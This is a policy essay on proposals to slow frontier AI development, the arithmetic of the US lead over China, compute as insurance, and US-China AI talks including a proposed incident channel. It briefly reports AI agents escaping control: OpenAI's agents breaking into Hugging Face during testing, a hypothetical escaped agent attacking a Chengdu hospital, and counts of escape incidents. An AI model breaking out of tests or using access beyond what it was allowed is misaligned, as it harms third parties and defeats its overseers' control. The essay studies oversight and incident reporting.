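A company may still slow down alone, and a rival may follow if the two have not agreed to do so. Competitors can also write common safety standards, because courts generally weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. Agreeing to limit training speed or to set a shared release date would do more to slow the frontier, but it carries a much greater legal risk.

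Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver. Congress could grant one, or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also impose the limit by law, so companies wouldn't need to make a deal. Amodei prefers regulation because it would also cover companies that don't want to cooperate. The Accord has no legal force, so it doesn't protect companies from antitrust claims.

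The second step therefore depends on politicians as much as on the companies, because a president who opposes a slowdown can block it by declining to help.

### Replies from companies and governments

Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no specific policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns.

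President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September. He called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". If that is right, a pause would be too dangerous for the United States unless China paused too.

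Beijing was also hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The best-known Chinese criticism, that the essay was a "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the state-run Global Times, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, apparently by mistake. The Decoder had already used it in June about an earlier essay by Amodei.

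The Chinese criticism was mostly about containment rather than slowing down. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily as saying the companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. The newspaper also said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls, but Chinese state media have already rejected those terms.

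### How much of the lead would a slowdown cost?

The China objection depends on how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. Suppose American and Chinese models normally improve at the same speed, so the lead stays constant. If American companies work at half speed for 12 months while Chinese companies keep their usual pace, the Americans make six months of progress and their lead shrinks by six months.

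China's loss depends on how much it copies. Let f be the share of Chinese progress that comes from following American models, whether through distillation, published methods or simply knowing what works. If this share slows in proportion to American progress and China's own research continues as before, Chinese models improve at a speed of (1 − f) + f/2, or 1 − f/2. Over 12 months they make 12 − 6f months of progress, compared with six for American models. The lead therefore shrinks by

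(12 − 6f) − 6 = 6(1 − f) months.

| Copied share of Chinese progress (f) | Reduction in the lead | What remains of a lead of 6 to 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 0 to 2 months |
| 0.25 | 4.5 months | 1.5 to 3.5 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 3 to 5 months |
| 0.75 | 1.5 months | 4.5 to 6.5 months |

Nobody has measured f. In *America First*, mtslive discusses a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of where Kimi K3's abilities came from, and concludes that if something like it is true, slowing American models alone would probably slow open models elsewhere too. But mtslive doesn't know how confident Leech is in his numbers, calls this argument speculation, and proposes that someone measure how much each foreign release depends on American models.

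Compute figures give another rough estimate. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. At that rate, Chinese research alone would produce about 53% of American progress. If Chinese models keep pace, something else must supply the remaining 47%. Attributing all of it to copying gives an f of 0.47 and a loss of about three months. With IFP's larger estimate of the compute gap, American research is four times as fast, so f rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to a month and a half. Both values of f are probably too high, because some of the difference must come from Chinese laboratories' more efficient methods.

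The calculation also assumes that copying slows down immediately. If Chinese companies copy what American companies did six months earlier, they would spend the first half of the slowdown catching up with work done at full speed. With f at 0.5, the lead would shrink by four and a half months, then partly recover, leaving a net loss of three months. The risk would be greatest around the end of the slowdown, when American politicians would also be most likely to abandon it.

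Amodei hopes to delay dangerous capabilities by a year or two, but one year at half speed would delay them by only six months. A one-year delay would take two years at half speed and shorten the lead by 12(1 − f) months, or six months if f is 0.5. That would use up most or all of the current lead, and a two-year delay would require twice as much. The current lead might allow a short slowdown but not the one he has in mind, so his insistence on a larger lead and on talks with China makes sense on his own terms.

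Cracking down on distillation would slow Chinese progress in absolute terms, even though it would also weaken the tie between Chinese and American progress. Suppose f is 0.5 and the crackdown removes half of the copied progress. In a year when American development runs at half speed, Chinese models would then gain 7.5 months of progress instead of nine, and the American lead would shrink by 1.5 months instead of three.

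Holding back public releases could also protect the lead, as mtslive suggests, but it would do little about the dangers that worry Amodei most. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and recursive self-improvement also happens before release.

### Compute as insurance

Parrack's essay for Forethought argues that a lead of a few months matters less than it seems. He assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its advantage over China. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States can do this because its real advantage is in compute, which he estimates at about nine to one.

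An American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could divert some of it and still do research faster. By the square-root rule, the options look like this:

| Compute used for research (Chinese laboratory = 1) | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory | Compared with full American speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (all of it) | 1.9 times | 100% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 76% |
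| 1 | the same | 53% |

Parrack suggests that an American company spend about twice as much as China on research and use the rest of its resources for safety and security, which would make it about a quarter slower than at full speed. He expects the American lead to grow even so, but he compares laboratories at equal capability. A Chinese laboratory that is behind can also copy the leaders, and this has so far been enough to keep the gap roughly constant.

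He adds that pacing might not slow companies down overall, since careful companies avoid setbacks like OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release. But those setbacks have been small so far. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days altogether, whereas a year at half speed would set a company back six months. Avoiding such setbacks would save enough time to offset only mild pacing, unless pacing also prevented a much worse accident.

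His argument about espionage is stronger. If China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, American companies can lose the advantage of months of work overnight, and they are not on course to protect themselves against a determined government. Time spent on security could preserve more of the lead than the slowdown would give up.

Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute when the United States can't, that export controls might fail during the slowdown, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. His figures allow a rough assessment of each.

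Chinese laboratories could threaten an individual American company's lead by pooling their compute. If the company had 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese laboratories, the four together would have slightly more than the company. The United States as a whole would still have far more compute than China, but American companies would probably need government help to combine their efforts.

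If export controls fail, the case for pacing could no longer hold. If large chip exports cut the ratio of total American to Chinese compute to two, the level that IFP projects for newly added compute, American research would be 1.4 times as fast as Chinese research at full speed and 0.7 times as fast at half speed. The United States needs at least four times China's compute to match Chinese research while running at half speed. A government therefore needs export controls more if it wants to slow down than if it wants to race.

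The United States could recover from accidentally losing the lead if officials noticed quickly. An American laboratory that was three months behind but moving at 1.9 times the Chinese speed would need a little over three months to catch up. But officials mostly see released models, and a Chinese company or the Chinese state could keep a better one secret. Catching up would also come too late if a few months in the lead were enough for China to gain a lasting advantage.

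Parrack also has an argument that doesn't depend on faster research. If the two countries' models were about equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, both in the economy and in defence. This would be a considerable advantage in production. It would help less in cyber defence, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defenders have missed.

### Keeping China behind

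Trump opposes Amodei's slowdown but shares his aim of staying ahead of China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains why this is hard. Beijing can restrict rare earths, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that American data centres use many Chinese components. In September the administration also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models. thezvi reports that Amodei has since endorsed three bills to strengthen controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

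The New Indian Express compares Amodei's essay with a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

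The criticism is partly fair. Chip controls can keep a follower from overtaking the leader even if it still wants to, and in the arithmetic above they do so by slowing China's research. But they don't give China a reason to slow down voluntarily. Evidence about incidents might give it one, and the United States would give up much less by sharing that evidence than by lifting its export controls.

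Others question whether the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead covers, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Two writers for Lawfare call it a fallacy that the United States can't regulate AI at home because China won't. Neither objection rules out a decisive advantage, but both imply that those who think one is close need to explain how it would come about.

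### Who would benefit

Critics on the right see the plan as a way for Anthropic to restrain its competitors. Il Foglio calls it a cartel of the largest American companies and an example of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then gets the government to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative expects rules that only rich companies can afford. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued decades ago that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

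Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It published the essay two months before its shares began trading, and tighter limits on distillation and chips would hurt Chinese companies that undercut its prices. In a paper from May, it had already called for similar measures to secure a commanding lead by 2028. This interest doesn't mean the policy is wrong, however, and some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain as pure self-interest. It accepted evaluators and delayed its pretraining without waiting for a law to bind its rivals.

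An evaluator costing $200 million a year would be a modest expense for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. A law that applied only to frontier developers would spare most start-ups, but a new company would start to bear the costs just as it became a serious competitor. Paying evaluators from a common fund, with contributions in proportion to revenue, would solve much of this problem. Anthropic's willingness to support such a fund would be better evidence of its motives than anything in the essay.

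thezvi criticises Amodei from the other side, for doing too little. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a pause is about China and verification. If he would not, he must think that AI's benefits or the prospects for building it safely justify continuing anyway, and he has argued for that much less thoroughly.

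### Pacing under stated conditions

IFP is more cautious than Amodei about slowing frontier development and more specific about how to do it. It finds that AI research is becoming more automated, but doubts that anyone knows how much this will speed up progress. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR forecast predicts that AI will do more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. Even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, for instance if a shortage of data held it back.

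The institute also finds the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy. It proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and compute from that research into safety work or into wider use of existing models. Capabilities might still grow much faster than they do today. This answers part of the China objection, because the United States would slow down only if the danger appeared. But someone has to set the thresholds in advance, and Anthropic's experience with its own capability thresholds suggests that the test results will often be ambiguous.

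Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. They include giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, requiring companies to disclose more about automated research, and tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

It also wants the government and industry to develop ways of verifying an agreement to slow down, including a data centre built so that outsiders can check what its chips are doing. Existing methods are far from adequate. Amodei's model is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. IFP therefore recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing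 to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth before either country needs them.

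## The US-China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments can share evidence about incidents or prepare to verify a slowdown only if they talk regularly, and until 2026 they hardly did. Since 2024 their officials have held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, and their presidents have discussed it at several summits. The governments have not agreed on anything that would slow AI development, but they have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI risks, and that each side should be able to alert the other to serious incidents.

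### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to it at a summit in California six months earlier. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued separate statements and announced no agreement. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

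In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment. The United States did not have to change its nuclear policy, which already required a human to make that decision. The commitment also does not cover the information behind the decision, so a president could order a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and still comply with it.

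Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The summit's clearest results were on trade, including a new Board of Trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the May and September summits together also produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, describes the September talks as a follow-up to the Beijing summit.

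### What the two sides published in September

The AI talks of September 2026 were part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. It calls the talks the first AI dialogue, although the two governments had already held one in Geneva.

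According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported before the talks that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves". In a post that many observers read as a statement of China's conditions, the state broadcaster CCTV called for the talks to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and for the United States to show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies.

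Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House released a fact sheet late the next day. Berkowitz (2026) quotes it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both sides agreed to use | AI |
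| Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the name, the two versions are almost identical, so the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording. The White House claimed that both sides would use "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement doesn't use the term. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The difference has little practical effect as long as both governments mean AI in general. But if someone later read "super intelligence" in its usual sense of AI far more capable than people, a channel for SI incidents would cover no system that exists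 today.

Both texts omit more important details. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The commentator Wang Zhiyuan, writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, considered the channel still only a concept in late September. He reported that the two sides disagreed over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, and that China was unwilling to let one side define it alone.

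### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump said that he and Xi both thought AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but he is not reported to have said what they would be. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he feared losing the American lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good".

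Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two of his sentences, which differ in scope. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second, a commander could approve an operation and then let software choose each target.

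The Chinese account doesn't mention the military. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He had used almost the same words about human control at the Shanghai conference in July. VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

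The military understanding is therefore known only from one American official's account. That account may be accurate, since Beijing has not publicly contradicted it and had already accepted a narrower understanding on nuclear weapons. Both governments put the narrower one in writing in 2024, which makes it the stronger commitment. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises a question that nobody has publicly answered, which is whether a human would have to approve the whole operation or each individual attack.

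An incident that CNN reported in September suggests that human involvement guarantees little. According to Wang's summary, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter. If the story is true, Bessent's rule would not have stopped the people involved, because they made every decision in the operation themselves and most of them believed the chatbot.

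### The November round and Miami

United Daily News reported that the next official round was due on 27 November and that officials were preparing it through the trade consultations. On 24 November, a caption to an article by the law professor Abiri on the website of the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as planned for that month. By early December, no public report had confirmed that the meeting took place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed it.

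The presidents' next opportunity to add to the agreements on AI is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The Romanian report *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) states that new technologies are on the agenda.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that US and Chinese defence officials also discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The two sides have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American administration have slowed it. If the two militaries find it this hard to agree on familiar dangers such as near-collisions at sea, agreeing on rules for AI incidents could take longer.

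### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test early one Saturday and get into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's systems begin to fail. Chinese security staff trace the traffic to a data centre in Oregon, but they can't tell whether a company, a criminal or the US military is responsible. With a working channel, the next hours might go like this:

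1. The company notices the traffic at 3:00, shuts the agents down at 3:40 and reports to a federal office by 6:00, as the law requires.
2. Technicians at the office compare the report with a threshold that both countries have accepted. A foreign hospital has lost service, so the incident qualifies.
3. The office sends its Chinese counterpart the times and network addresses, and explains that nobody ordered the attack.
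4. Chinese technicians check the hospital's records. If the traffic from those addresses stopped at 3:40, that part of the American account is true.
5. Both offices brief their leaders, who have an explanation before they decide how to respond.

Even then, China could not be sure the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it could send the same message. The best evidence would be the records of the test, which the company would be very reluctant to hand over. A channel can still prevent a hasty response by giving the other side something to check.

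The first step, in which AI companies report safety incidents to the government, is currently the weakest. Lianhe Zaobao's *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, an opinion article in a Singaporean newspaper, points out that no US federal law explicitly requires such reports. Bills that would require them have stalled, and the White House Accord sets no deadline for telling a regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system but can't enforce one. State reporting deadlines, even New York's 72 hours, are too long for an emergency.

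Along with a shorter deadline, companies would need to monitor their agents well enough to detect an escape within hours, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely cause until 20 July. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing would have had a week to draw its own conclusions.

Experts disagree about the threshold for one government to warn the other about an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Wang cites a British research group, CLTR, that recorded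 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July. Most would never concern the other country, so a low threshold could bury urgent warnings among trivial ones. If the threshold were high, neither side would hear about the minor break-ins that often precede a serious one.

A scale proposed by the Chinese expert Liu Chong could avoid this choice by linking each level of risk to a level of response. For example, technicians might exchange a weekly list of minor cases, while an attack on a hospital would require a call within hours. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems. China's technical standards already sort AI risks into five levels, so its officials would find such a scale familiar. The two governments would still have to agree on which incidents belong at each level.

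The channel also needs technical staff who can judge a report at any hour. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could employ them. CAISI is an obvious candidate in the United States, but China has no equally obvious one because so many bodies there share responsibility for AI safety. Each country would have to authorize one office to send a warning without waiting for other offices.

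Finally, both sides have secrets to protect, and Triolo thinks this will determine whether the channel lasts. To explain how an agent got into a system, the American office might have to describe a security flaw that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. The Chinese office might reveal how it monitors its networks. An agreed form could limit the first message to what the other side needs to stop the damage, such as addresses, times and affected systems, and leave the method of attack for later.

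A well-designed channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withheld such contacts when relations were bad, which is when an AI channel would matter most.

### Proposals for the dialogue

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the CCTV-linked social media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists three Chinese aims for the November round. The first is for the two governments to agree on how to classify and grade risks. The second is for them to then settle which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The third is to make the talks part of a wider framework in which more countries have a say. The first two aims would supply much of what the September texts left out. The third could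 slow the talks by requiring other countries' consent, which a bilateral channel doesn't need.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies can ignore best practices. Abiri would go further and have the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

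The Center for American Progress proposed the most ambitious agenda, with five deliverables for September.

| Proposed deliverable | Result by early December |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in principle, no known procedure |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development | None published |
| A working group, with a date, on using tests and restrictions to pace the frontier | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing |
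| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on AI alignment and control | None |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and pacing | None, only separate accounts that mention human control |

The governments adopted the proposal that requires the least of their companies and avoided anything about the speed of AI development. The fourth deliverable looks like a missed opportunity. The think tank argues that better methods of controlling AI don't give a country a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret raises the risk that someone else builds an uncontrollable model. Americans could benefit from publishing their methods even if China didn't reciprocate, if Chinese developers used them in open-weight models. But some methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful, so companies might not agree on which ones to publish.

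The report also recommends starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks honest evidence about such incidents is a good way to influence China. A briefing would require no treaty and would give Chinese officials a better basis for judging the danger than American warnings. It could also confirm what the think tank suspects Beijing already believes, that the most urgent risk comes from American laboratories.

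### Why the agreements do not cover speed

A warning about an escaped agent helps the country that receives it and reduces the sender's risk of retaliation, so sending one is useful even if the other side never does. A country that slows down alone, however, may lose its lead, and neither country can yet check what happens inside the other's data centres. The two governments have therefore agreed on measures that require little sacrifice and carry little risk if the other side cheats. Bessent ruled out a slowdown on 8 September, before the talks had begun, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

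Trump and Xi's personal rapport made it easier for them to agree but doesn't explain what they agreed on. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Biden and Xi had no such friendship and still reached the nuclear statement. The rapport also didn't prevent the chip rule that Washington released three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who sees Beijing's warmth largely as a way to stop further export controls. Agreements that depend on two men could lapse when either leaves office.

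Trade bargaining gave the AI talks a venue and senior negotiators. He Lifeng and Bessent already met regularly, so they could add AI to their agenda without setting up a new process. There is no evidence that either side traded an AI promise for a tariff cut. According to Wang, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not on the agenda. This probably helped, because a dispute over chips could have taken up all the time, as mutual complaints had in Geneva. The link to trade also means the AI talks may stop if the trade truce collapses after 10 January.

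The incidents of 2026 best explain the channel. AI agents had broken into real systems in July, and the September agreement dealt with that kind of event. The timing doesn't support Wang's view that CNN's 18 September story about the cargo ship was the immediate cause, since the Center for American Progress had proposed a red phone before the talks and American officials had already wanted to discuss AI-directed attacks. The cargo ship incident itself may still have influenced officials who had known about it since the spring. But the July break-ins can't explain why the presidents took up AI in May, so worry about what new models could do must have begun earlier.

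The effect of the small capability gap is harder to judge. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Chan told Agence France-Presse that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. Both can be right, because a government that feels safely ahead can risk discussing incidents, but not a slowdown as long as the one Amodei wants unless China slows down too.

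In refusing to pause, Bessent assumes that China would not join in, but the evidence for this is thin. According to the Center for American Progress, the CCTV post proposed "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Beijing might have meant only to constrain American companies, and a media post doesn't commit the government to anything. Still, American officials could find out by asking China which capabilities it would be willing to restrict and how it would let outsiders check, but there is no public record that they have asked.
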